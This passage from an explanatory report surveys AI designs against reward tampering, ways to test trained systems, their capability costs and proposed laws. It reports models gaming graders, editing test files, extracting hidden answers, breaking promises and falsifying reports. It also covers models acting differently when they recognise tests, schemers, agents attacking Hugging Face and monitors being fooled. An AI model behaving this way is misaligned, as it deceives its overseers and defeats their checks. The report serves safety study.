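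Planning is still a problem even with a short list of models. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates the agent's choice by searching every possible future up to a set number of steps. With a discount of 0.99 per step and an error of 0.01, it has to search 459 steps ahead. If each step had only ten possible outcomes, there would be 10^459 futures to examine, and the algorithm also takes the worst case over the plausible models at every step. They call the design intractable and hope that approximations that need less computation will keep its properties.

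Cohen told Hear This Idea that he had tried to build a pessimistic agent with Gaussian processes, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from a limited number of its values, and was stuck. He was more hopeful about RAMBO, a design by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes that trains two neural networks against each other. It trains a policy to earn as much predicted reward as possible, and a model of the environment to keep that reward low while still fitting past data reasonably well. The three researchers tested it on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot explore. Cohen thought a scaled-up version could plausibly produce a safe, superhuman reinforcement learner.

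In the camera problem, RAMBO's model could predict a reward of 0 for a covered camera without contradicting the records, since nobody has ever covered it. But training might not find that prediction. The theorem relies on a list of models that is certain to contain the twin, while a network trained by small adjustments represents only one model at a time and might lower the predicted reward somewhere else.

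### A guardrail that assumes the worst

Pessimism can also be built into a separate program that vetoes actions. Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and rejects the action if that probability is too high. Several theories may be reasonable, and nobody knows which one is right. To avoid underestimating the danger, the guardrail uses the highest estimate of harm that any of them gives, after giving less weight to theories that fit the evidence badly.

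If observations are independent, the true theory eventually dominates and the bound is simple. An agent's observations are not independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. The bound for that case uses only the theories kept by the cautious imitator's rule for keeping policies, in which a smaller α keeps more of them. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm is never higher than the highest chance given by any kept theory. With a prior weight of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, α has to be below 0.001.

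The test of the guardrail used a simulated slot machine with ten levers. If a payout was too high, the machine exploded and the game ended. A hidden list of ten yes-or-no values determined how much each lever paid on average, so there were 1,024 possible theories. Each game lasted up to 25 turns, and each setting was run for 10,000 games.

- With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every lever. The agents seldom died and earned little.
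- With α close to 1, it rejected few levers and the agents died often. Levers with a 50% chance of exploding usually received too low an estimate.
- In between, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged the predictions of all the theories. Sometimes it earned less and had more deaths, and sometimes the reverse.

Being 95% sure of the bound here would require an α below about 0.00005, near the end of the range where the agent does very little. Repeated risk was also a problem. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory let many agents die when it allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of harm, since 25 actions at that limit have about a 93% chance of killing the agent.

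Bengio and colleagues do not claim to have a working safeguard. They have no limit on how much the guardrail might overestimate harm, and they note that simple theories may treat harmless actions as harmful and still fit the data, however much is collected. They also ask how designers could ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the estimate. The guardrail does not change the agent's goals, so an agent that would gain from covering the camera still gains from finding a way to do it that looks safe.

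### Scientist AI

A guardrail that is itself an agent could have its own reasons to interfere. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail called Scientist AI, which is meant to have no lasting goals and to do nothing except calculate answers. One part generates causal theories to explain data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree, however, and considers how the system could acquire some by accident or through deliberate modification.

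*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Yoshua Bengio, makes a mathematical case for the idea. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes two design choices. First, the predictor learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so it can explain what people write without adopting their goals. Second, training rewards it for how well its hypotheses explain the data and never for what happens after it answers, a property the researchers call consequence invariance. In a causal diagram, no path would lead from the effects of an answer to the predictor's score, so the predictor would gain nothing by influencing the world or the equipment that scores it.

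The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than staying silent, would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If an answer raises the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the log-odds rise by about 2.3. A second threshold limits the increase over the whole deployment, because answers that are each acceptable may do harm together. The theorems bound the probability that training produces a predictor that exceeds this second limit. According to LawZero, that probability is extremely small under clearly stated conditions, because serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers and the training method does not encourage it.

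That argument is about the predictor's motives, but most of the objections are about its task. Bengio said in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that it was important for the guardrail to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. So the guardrail has to improve whenever the agent does. The distal model in the camera problem, by contrast, protects the camera at every level of skill, as long as the model stays in the plausible set. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that the original proposal leaves the scope of the world model undefined, and argues that a guardrail would have to forecast the human social world as well as the physical one to veto harmful outputs effectively.

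*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a more general limit for language models that can produce any finite text. A computable guardrail can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, a guardrail that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The theorem does not rule out a guardrail that promises only a low probability of harm, and it does not show how often mistakes would occur in practice. But for some policies, better engineering cannot remove the overcaution seen with the slot machine. Researchers in Montreal are still building Scientist AI, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

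## Testing whether a trained system has the promised property

Most of the theorems so far describe an algorithm that chooses by a stated rule, such as taking the plan with the best worst case. Companies deploy neural networks, and nobody writes such a rule for them. Training scores the network's actions and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. A short horizon or a penalty changes the scores, but many different networks can earn the same scores, and some may plan in ways the objective never rewarded.

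### What training leaves open

Researchers call one form of this problem goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the term for agents that keep their skills in new circumstances but pursue the wrong goal. For example, an agent that had learned to open boxes with keys went on skilfully collecting keys in a new setting where most of them were useless. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, which excludes failures due to incompetence.

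Making an agent more capable does not correct a wrong goal. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann point out that a better model of the world helps an agent reach the goal it plans towards, even if that goal is wrong.

Suppose two networks are trained on the camera problem in one-day episodes, one counting only today's reward and the other a whole year's. If the equipment resets every night, neither network gains anything by starting the ten days of preparation. The two therefore behave identically and earn the same scores, so training cannot favour either. If the equipment stays as the agent left it, the network that counts a year's reward will sometimes give up today's 0.7 to prepare, and training will penalise it for the lower score. Training on a short horizon therefore removes a long-run aim only if the aim sometimes lowers the reward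 the network earns in training.

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes networks whose aims would not lower their scores in training. He calls them schemers. They are the planners in the deceptive-alignment argument from the section on imitation learners, which cooperate with training in order to gain power later. Cohen and Hutter's reply to that argument relied partly on the absence of reinforcement learning. Designers can catch an ordinary stray goal, such as curiosity, by putting the model in situations where pursuing it earns no reward, and then train the goal away. This test would not catch a schemer, because a schemer does whatever scores well.

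Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents may not pursue reward at all. In his example, an agent rewarded for picking up trash develops routines for recognising trash, going to it and putting it away. If he is right, short-horizon training is unlikely to produce an agent that pursues reward over the long term. But designers would also have less reason to rely on the short horizon, because a network made of routines doesn't maximise short-term reward either. Its behaviour around a loose camera would depend on which routines it had learned.

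The case that a trained system won't have long-run aims is strong for aims that would show in training, since training can penalise them. For aims that make no difference until after training, neither the case for them nor the case against them is strong, so designers have to test the trained network.

### A test procedure

The six-step test gives the agent a chance to alter its reward, varies how attractive that chance is, and compares the agent's behaviour with the behaviour predicted for its design.

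1. The testers write down how often the design should interfere under each condition. A prediction made afterwards can fit any result.
2. They build a copy of the agent's workplace with no connection to anything that matters. Honest work is possible there, and so is altering the reward or the scorer. The instructions make clear that altering it is forbidden, because an agent might otherwise take it for a permitted shortcut.
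3. They order the agent to interfere and record how often it succeeds and how long it takes. These are the p and s of the first section. An agent that fails even under orders can't pass the test in any useful sense.
4. They vary the pay-off, the delay and the risk of discovery one at a time. Interference might pay 0.6, 0.8 or 1 a day, and the extra reward might arrive at once or only after the episode ends. A guard might catch one attempt in ten or one in two.
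5. They run the same test on a network that somebody has deliberately trained to pursue reward. A test that does not catch this network would probably miss others.
6. They repeat the test on each link in reward provision. Carlsmith notes that models that want reward may differ in which part of the process they care about, so one might manipulate a sensor, another the human judge, and a third a number in a database.

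The table gives predictions for the camera problem with 30 days left, when interference yields 1 a day. As in the section on quantilizers, the worker interferes in one of every million plans.

| Agent | Instant interference, p = 0.9 | One day of preparation, p = 0.9 | One day of preparation, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learner | Always | Always | Never |
| Agent with a one-day horizon | Always | Never | Never |
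| Agent with a KL penalty, β = 0.5 | 14% | 2.6% | Almost never |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Never |
| Imitation learner | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Pessimistic agent | Never | Never | Never |

The row for the pessimistic agent applies if its plausible set still contains the distal model. A current-reward-function agent needs separate tests of whether it rewrites its reward function and whether it covers the camera.

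Testers can tell a short-sighted agent from an ordinary one only if interference takes time to prepare. A network trained on a short horizon that still spends a day preparing has failed the test. Testers can also vary the reward for interference to check whether the agent interferes for the sake of reward. An agent that covers the camera just as often when this yields a reward of 0.6 a day, less than honest work, probably has a bad habit or has misunderstood its instructions. That is still a fault, but a better reward design would not fix it.

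Testers need more runs when the predicted behaviour is rarer. With 300 runs per condition, they can measure a rate near 50% to within about 6 points. By the same 3/n calculation as in the section on quantilizers, 300 runs without the behaviour would show only that its rate is below about 1%, and confirming the quantilizer's rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such runs.

In a test, the agent's risk of discovery also has to match the risk it would face in use, which designers can easily overestimate. A researcher from METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting in place of an AI model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempts almost immediately.

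### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The available evidence comes from language models that do not follow any of the designs assessed here. Their behaviour shows that the incentive to interfere with a scorer matters in practice, but it does not show that any of the designs fails.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Carson Denison and colleagues, 2024) investigated reward tampering in language models. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in production training. Later researchers cite this study as evidence that training a model to cheat openly can make it misbehave in unrelated situations. Prompts that narrow the gap between what training rewards and what the developers intend partly reduce the effect.

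A more recent experiment, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, comes close to varying the pay-off. When the grader, the automated process that scores a model's output, rewards what the developers intend, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of model by changing what a model believes about its grader.

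In one test, researchers trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of fictional memos, news articles and academic papers. In one set, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The documents, about 4,600 for each belief, never described how AI models behave, so the copies could not imitate an example. If both copies use the quotation marks that the grader prefers in their own set, the model is following the grader.

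Each set had to describe two authorities with opposite preferences because, in early trials with only one, the models assumed that other authorities agreed with it. A model that adopted the grader's style in those trials might therefore have been trying to please its users.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one the users and one the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the results showed that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader when the two disagreed. The researchers attribute this to that version's weaker training and to the original model's preference for the grader.

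They then examined four snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's preferences had more influence on the latest snapshot than on the earliest. This growth was clear on two of the four main tests and uneven on the other two. When users, the company's leadership and a fictional EU law disagreed with one another, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training.

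The most striking result came from an honesty test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a coding task it could complete only with that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. Each figure comes from about 300 runs.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
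|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot's honesty depended mostly on what it thought the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

In both tests, the model could expect its reward within the same short task. The researchers varied what the grader rewarded, but not how long the reward took to arrive or how likely the model was to get caught. A model that cares only about its present task would produce the same results as one with long-run aims, so the tests do not show whether o3 had such aims. The results also come from a single training run.

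### Models that go after the scorer

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks, rewarding any program that passed automated unit tests. Both models learned to alter the scorer directly by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to these models as an independent check. For one feature of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

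Their documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had apparently learned a general habit of satisfying the grader as well as a particular trick. The difference between the two models also matched Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more strongly.

Cheating has made it difficult even to measure what some models can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR had reported similar behaviour in 2025 in *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*.

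METR summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

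METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, which is why the test procedure above has to forbid interference explicitly. OpenAI had the right to approve the published evaluation, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how an evaluation's scorer worked.

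The evidence for long-run aims is weaker. In its progress report covering March to June 2026, METR concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the work or appear to finish it. But METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. One would expect this from models that aim to score well on the current task, though it is also consistent with longer-term aims that the models had no good opportunity to pursue or that nobody detected.

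### What a clean result is worth

If a network trained on a short-horizon objective never interferes with reward provision in any test run, the testers have learned that it rarely interferes under those conditions. The result applies to other conditions only if the network would behave the same way in them. The main reason to doubt this is that a capable model may recognise the test and behave differently during it.

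Some models already choose the desired behaviour because they expect it to be rewarded or think they are being tested. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's and the users' preferences in the prompt, one model said it should side with the users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and wrote the code in the users' style. Both answers looked like good behaviour, which is one reason the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training documents.

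A clean result can be much weaker evidence if the network may have recognised the test. Suppose the testers think there is a 20% chance that the network has a hidden long-run aim. A network with such an aim would interfere in 30% of runs if it did not recognise the test, and never if it did.

If the system has a 90% chance of recognising each run as a test, independently of the others, it interferes in 3% of runs overall. Its chance of getting through 100 runs without interfering is then only about 5%, so a clean result should lower the testers' estimate from 20% to about 1%.

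But every run may share the same sign that it is a test, such as an office that is too tidy to be real. If there is a 90% chance that the network notices this sign, a network with a hidden aim has about a 90% chance of passing all 100 runs. The testers' 20% estimate that the network has a hidden aim should then fall only to about 18%, and another thousand runs of the same test would hardly lower it. Different kinds of test and records of the agent's ordinary work are better evidence than repetitions of one test. In its own risk assessment, METR gave little weight to standard tests of models' tendencies and to artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour.

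A test can also find no effect because it was set up badly. Højmark and colleagues warn that this might happen with an unfamiliar model, since they had to revise their documents and training method many times before they got reliable results. On some tasks their models seldom recalled the beliefs they had been taught, even though they could state them when asked directly. Including a network trained to seek reward, as in step 5, guards against this problem. It helps less when the concern is that a network recognises the test, because the reward-seeking network may be worse at this than the network the testers are worried about.

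Fewer visible faults are therefore not always a good sign. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, since worse tendencies would probably have come to light too. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol far less likely than GPT-5.5 to say it was being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol may notice tests less often, or it may notice them and not mention it.

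Measurements inside the network can help separate these possibilities. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the network's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found that unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training. Suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which shows that the representation was affecting what the model did. For a network trained on a short horizon, the equivalent check would be to look for a representation of reward received after the episode ends and test whether suppressing it changes the network's behaviour.

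## What each design costs in capability

A design that passes its tests may still do too little useful work for anyone to adopt it. Compared with an ordinary reinforcement learner that plans for long-term reward, a safer design may be unable to do some tasks and may do the rest less well. It may also take up the time of people who approve its actions, demonstrate the work or answer its questions.

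### The designs side by side

The table draws on the earlier sections, and its assumption numbers refer to the list of six in the first section.

| Design | Link or assumption it removes | What researchers proved | Tasks it can no longer do | Measured loss | Camera problem as p rises and s falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function agent | Rewriting the function no longer raises the score | An ideal agent keeps its original standard when it modifies itself | Tasks whose goal nobody can write down | No measurement | Rewriting never pays; covering the camera does, unless the function scores beliefs about the box |
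| Agent with a goal it cannot influence | The plan no longer affects which goal the agent learns | It never accepts a sure loss to steer its learning | Tasks that depend on corrections people make only after seeing its work | None on a small grid | Blocking the operators never pays; seizing the camera can, if the agent learned the wrong goal |
| Boxed agent (BoMAI) | No action affects the outside world before the episode ends (assumption 5) | It eventually matches its mentor, and becomes unambitious if the memory assumption holds | Anything that needs outside contact during an episode | No measurement, since nobody can run it | Outside equipment never pays; persuading the operator pays more |
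| Agent trained on approval (MONA) | Later rewards no longer count | It has no incentive to control later states or rewards | Plans whose steps the overseer cannot see the point of | Lower training reward in two language tasks, better true results in one | Ten-day plans never pay; covering the camera within one step does, unless the overseer notices |
| Imitation learner | The agent no longer searches for reward | The cautious version rarely causes a disaster that the person would almost never cause | Anything the person could not do | No lost clients in a simulated travel agency | No change |
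| Quantilizer | The search for the best plan has a limit | Its expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's | Plans the base policy almost never produces | Somewhat worse than imitation on two of three simulated tasks | At most 1/q times the worker's rate per draw |
| Reinforcement learner with a KL penalty | None; unusual behaviour costs reward | A learned base policy can make reward-seeking cheap | Unusual plans, unless their reward is large | GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teaching in 85% to 89% of comparisons | Interference becomes more likely |
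| Pessimistic agent | The agent no longer pays for information (assumption 2) | It eventually matches its mentor and probably never causes an unprecedented event | Anything that needs an untried method | No measurement | Never pays while the distal model stays plausible |

The imitator, the quantilizer and the pessimistic agent stay close to what people already do, so they lose the ability to find new strategies. BoMAI can find new strategies but cannot try them outside the room. The two designs at the top of the table can search as freely as an ordinary learner, but their designers have to choose the right variable, default policy or model of human behaviour before the agent starts. A mistake leaves a capable agent pursuing the wrong goal with no limit on its search.

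The few measured losses come from small simulations and weak models, so a company can't use them to estimate what it would lose by adopting one of these designs.

### Projects with delayed results

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that keeps working indefinitely but never plans more than N steps ahead. It therefore never develops a new capability that would become useful only after N steps.

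In the camera problem, a horizon short enough to deter interference also rules out some honest work. Suppose a project takes d days, during which the agent earns nothing, and then raises its daily reward from 0.7 to 0.9. With a horizon of N days and no approval, the agent starts the project only if 0.9(N − d) > 0.7N, which means N > 4.5d. Interference that takes s days to prepare and succeeds nine times in ten increases the agent's expected reward when N > 4.5s. A horizon can therefore allow the project and deter interference only if the project takes less time than preparing to interfere.

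If interference takes ten days of preparation, a horizon of 45 days permits almost any project shorter than ten days. If interference is also certain to succeed, the safe horizon falls to about 33 days and the longest permitted project to about 7.4 days. If preparation takes one day, the longest permitted project is under a day. A more capable agent therefore needs a shorter horizon, which rules out more of the honest work it has become able to do.

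METR's June 2026 time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol give a rough idea of how long such tasks are. The estimate is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and 71 hours if those runs are excluded, or about a day and a half to nearly two weeks of a skilled person's working time. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) projected a full workweek for early 2027, which falls within that range.

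These hours measure how long a person would need, but an agent's horizon counts its own steps, and the agent may finish the same work in far less time. However fast it is, a one-step agent trained without approval cannot do such tasks if the reward arrives only when the finished program works. An agent trained on approval can do them as long as an overseer sees why each step helps. BoMAI could write a long program in one episode if its operator stayed in the room, but it could not test the program on outside users and then revise it.

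### Results on the tasks that remain

Ordinary training usually looks better when developers compare rewards. Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA agent will earn less reward than an ordinary learner "almost by definition", because it doesn't optimise total reward.

The designs rank differently when judged by the number on the box. Over a year with p = 0.9 and s = 10, the ordinary learner expects a reward of 319.5, but it stops working and the box falls to 0. An imitator keeps the box at 0.7, for a total of 255.5. A MONA agent that spends the first day on repairs reaches 327.6, provided its overseer recognises the value of the repairs. A pessimistic agent could reach 328.5 if the best existing method yields 0.9 a day and the agent has seen enough to be sure of that. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 gets between about 259 and 321, depending on whether good plans stay good all year.

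Safe designs lose the most capability where an ordinary learner would have found an excellent plan that no person understands. Farquhar and colleagues describe a trade-off between an agent's ability to find such plans and the strength of the evidence that its actions do good. An agent playing chess or Go needs little of that evidence because the rules define a win exactly, but an agent running a company needs far more, because a plan that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit an error in the reward.

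### Human time per task

The table assumes a task that would take a skilled person 11.3 hours, which the agent divides into 45 steps, each worth about 15 minutes of that person's work. It also assumes that judging a step takes five minutes, and that a mentor who answers a question does the whole step, which takes 15 minutes.

| Arrangement | Human time per attempt |
|---|---|
| A person does the task alone | 11 hours 18 minutes |
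| A person approves every step, in or out of a sealed room | 3 hours 45 minutes |
| A cautious imitator asks about 4% of steps, as in the travel agency | 27 minutes |
| A model gives approval after people judged 1% of the steps in 100,000 training attempts, with the cost spread over 100,000 later tasks | About 2 minutes |
| A mentored agent's questions grow with the square root of time, averaged over its first million steps | Under 1 minute |

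The agent completes tasks of this length only half the time. If nobody notices a failure until the end and the agent then starts again, approving every step takes an average of 7.5 hours per finished task, about two-thirds of the time needed to do the work by hand. Smaller steps increase this time. If designers limit each step to one minute of human work because a more capable agent can do damage in a single step, an overseer who needs a minute to judge each step spends as long as a person doing the task alone.

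The less demanding arrangements rely on less certain assumptions. The 4% comes from a single simulation, and the square-root rate is only an illustration. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has no such bound. Replacing people with an approval model saves the most time, but the agent can then gain by misleading the model.

Farquhar and colleagues note that approval during training can come from slow sources such as tournaments, because no customer is waiting for an answer.

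### Adding long-horizon training to a safe design

A company could start with a safe design and then add some ordinary reinforcement learning to recover the lost performance. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen called language models trained on human feedback an "unholy hybrid" of imitation and reinforcement learning.

Cohen also explained why the extra training might work so well. An imitator may need more than human ability to predict exactly what a person will write, even when that person is writing without much thought, but it uses this ability to produce ordinary human text. Training it towards another objective could let it use the ability for other tasks, although he was unsure how easy that would be. The imitator's ordinary output would then be a poor guide to what the retrained system could do.

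A small amount of long-horizon training can undo a short-sighted design. Suppose training gives weight w to the ordinary year-long reward and weight 1 − w to the MONA score, and that the overseer does not understand what the first day of preparation is for. MONA scores that day at most 0.7 below a day of honest work. The ordinary objective scores the interference plan 64 above a year of honest work. Preparing therefore wins when

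64w > 0.7(1 − w),

which holds once w is above about 1.1%. If the overseer is slightly suspicious and gives the preparation 10% less approval, the threshold rises to 29%. At zero approval it is 80%. In other words, a mixture is about as safe as the overseer's judgement of each step, and MONA's main attraction was that it did not need the overseer to detect the harm.

Farquhar and colleagues propose a more controlled mixture, in which the agent counts its rewards for the next M steps and an approval score covers everything after that. The cut-off is sharp, unlike a discount that shrinks later rewards gradually. But when M is above 1, rewards beyond the cut-off still have some influence, because the agent's next choice affects the rewards that count now and will take account of rewards one step further ahead. Farquhar and colleagues find this influence hard to predict but expect it to be more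 benign than ordinary training.

Another compromise is to let the agent finish the task in a simulator and base approval on the result. A perfect simulator would bring back all the incentives of ordinary training. With an imperfect one, the agent at least cannot learn to exploit anything the simulator leaves out, so if a simulation of the camera problem had no camera, the agent would never be rewarded for covering the lens. Farquhar and colleagues think this compromise gives up most of MONA's benefits.

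Jakub Kraus, who interviewed Cohen, expected businesses to avoid constraints like BoMAI's without outside intervention. Cohen thought that people could build such an agent, but said that it could not deal with the economy at high frequency. MONA gives up less capability. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it yet, but they advise against full-horizon training on a reward that includes a monitor's verdict unless the developer is willing to accept reasoning hidden from that monitor.

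### Combining designs

Some designs guard against different kinds of interference and can be combined. MONA does not stop an agent from covering the camera in one step. A quantilizer limits how often any single action occurs, but it allows a six-step plan if each step scores well. An agent that samples from the best 10% of the worker's actions, scored by approval, would have both protections. Steps towards the camera would earn no extra score unless the overseer saw some use in them, and the agent would interfere in a single step at most ten times as often as the worker does.

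How a quantilizer over an imitator behaves depends on which imitator the designers use. If the worker would never cover the camera but an ordinary predictor gives that action a probability of one in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may do it one time in ten. The cautious imitator avoids this as long as it keeps the worker's true policy among its candidates. But the designers would have to exempt its requests for help from the selection, because the quantilizer would otherwise discard them whenever some other action had a higher score.

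Pessimism would help BoMAI with its memory-cell problem. Planting a suggestion that makes the operator alter the record later is worth more than 7 under the memory-cell model but exactly 7 under the correct one, the same as honest work. For a pessimistic agent that keeps both models, the two options therefore have the same worst-case value, and any effort spent on the suggestion makes honest work the better choice. The room would limit the damage if the agent's set of plausible models omitted the correct one. But BoMAI's safety theorem concerns an agent that follows its single most probable model, so the combination would need a new theorem.

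Combining designs also combines their limits. A pessimistic agent in a box is limited to tasks that can be done inside the room and have a precedent, and it needs both a mentor and an operator. A box, an approval score and a mentor may all fail if the agent can persuade the people involved, so using all three may be little safer than using one.

### Restricting long-term planning agents by law

A developer who accepts these losses in capability alone may lose business to one who doesn't, which is one argument for rules that bind everyone. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in Science in April 2024, Cohen and colleagues proposed that "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs" (long-term planning agents) and that governments should tightly control the resources needed to build them. They preferred a ban to mandatory tests because they thought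 tests were unlikely to reveal the danger in a sufficiently capable agent.

Their definition covers any algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. It excludes BoMAI and short-sighted agents, and Cohen would exempt pure imitators of people. It appears to cover a pessimistic agent with a long horizon, a current-reward-function agent and an agent that learns a goal it can't influence, though researchers designed all three to be safer. MONA is a borderline case because its overseer does the long-term predicting. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that some long-term planners would be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody knows how to identify or build them. He accepted that the ban would stop some safe systems, and wanted governments to relax it as the science improves.

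Regulators would also need to decide which agents are capable enough to be covered. Cohen suggested a list of dangerous capabilities and what he called a crude estimate of the computation needed to reach them. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, agrees that nobody should build such agents but objects to measuring them by training computation. Much of an agent's ability to plan now comes from computation it does while working. Including that computation in the measure would be difficult, because many copies can run in parallel and one run can reuse the results of another.

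Osogami would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person. If experience shows that sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators would allow T. Regulators would not have to look inside the agent, but the camera problem shows a weakness in the rule. If interference takes ten days to prepare, every nine-day run ends before the agent touches the camera, so a clean record at nine days is weak evidence about day eleven. The rule would work better if someone checked for such preparations at the end of each run.

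*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring how rigid an agent's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal, all from its network's internal activity. Regulators could then limit these properties industry by industry, and insurers could charge more for agents that score higher. This would allow some of the work that a ban would forbid. However, the proposal comes without experiments, and persistence is a poor way to tell safe agents from dangerous ones, since an agent needs it as much for a year of honest work as for ten days of preparing to intervene in its reward.

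US lawmakers have mostly defined the danger by capability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. The House version generally counts a system as advanced if its training used at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

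That threshold would cover many systems that Cohen's proposal would not restrict. Osogami estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 2024 language model, took about 4 × 10^25 operations, and the threshold would also apply to a pure imitator of that size. Developers could not modify or fine-tune an existing covered system during the pause, so they could not retrain it on a shorter horizon.

Another Senate bill, S. 2938, comes closer to the Science proposal. Congress Docket's summary lists long-term autonomous operation among the features that define superintelligence. But according to the summary, the bill would also base regulatory decisions on empirical testing, which Cohen and colleagues expect to fail for the most capable agents.

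Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders bill, but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The House and Senate versions were still in committee that month, and Sanders plans to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The Trump administration's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a model's release. Lau and colleagues also report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require more incident reporting, along with disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little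 human involvement.
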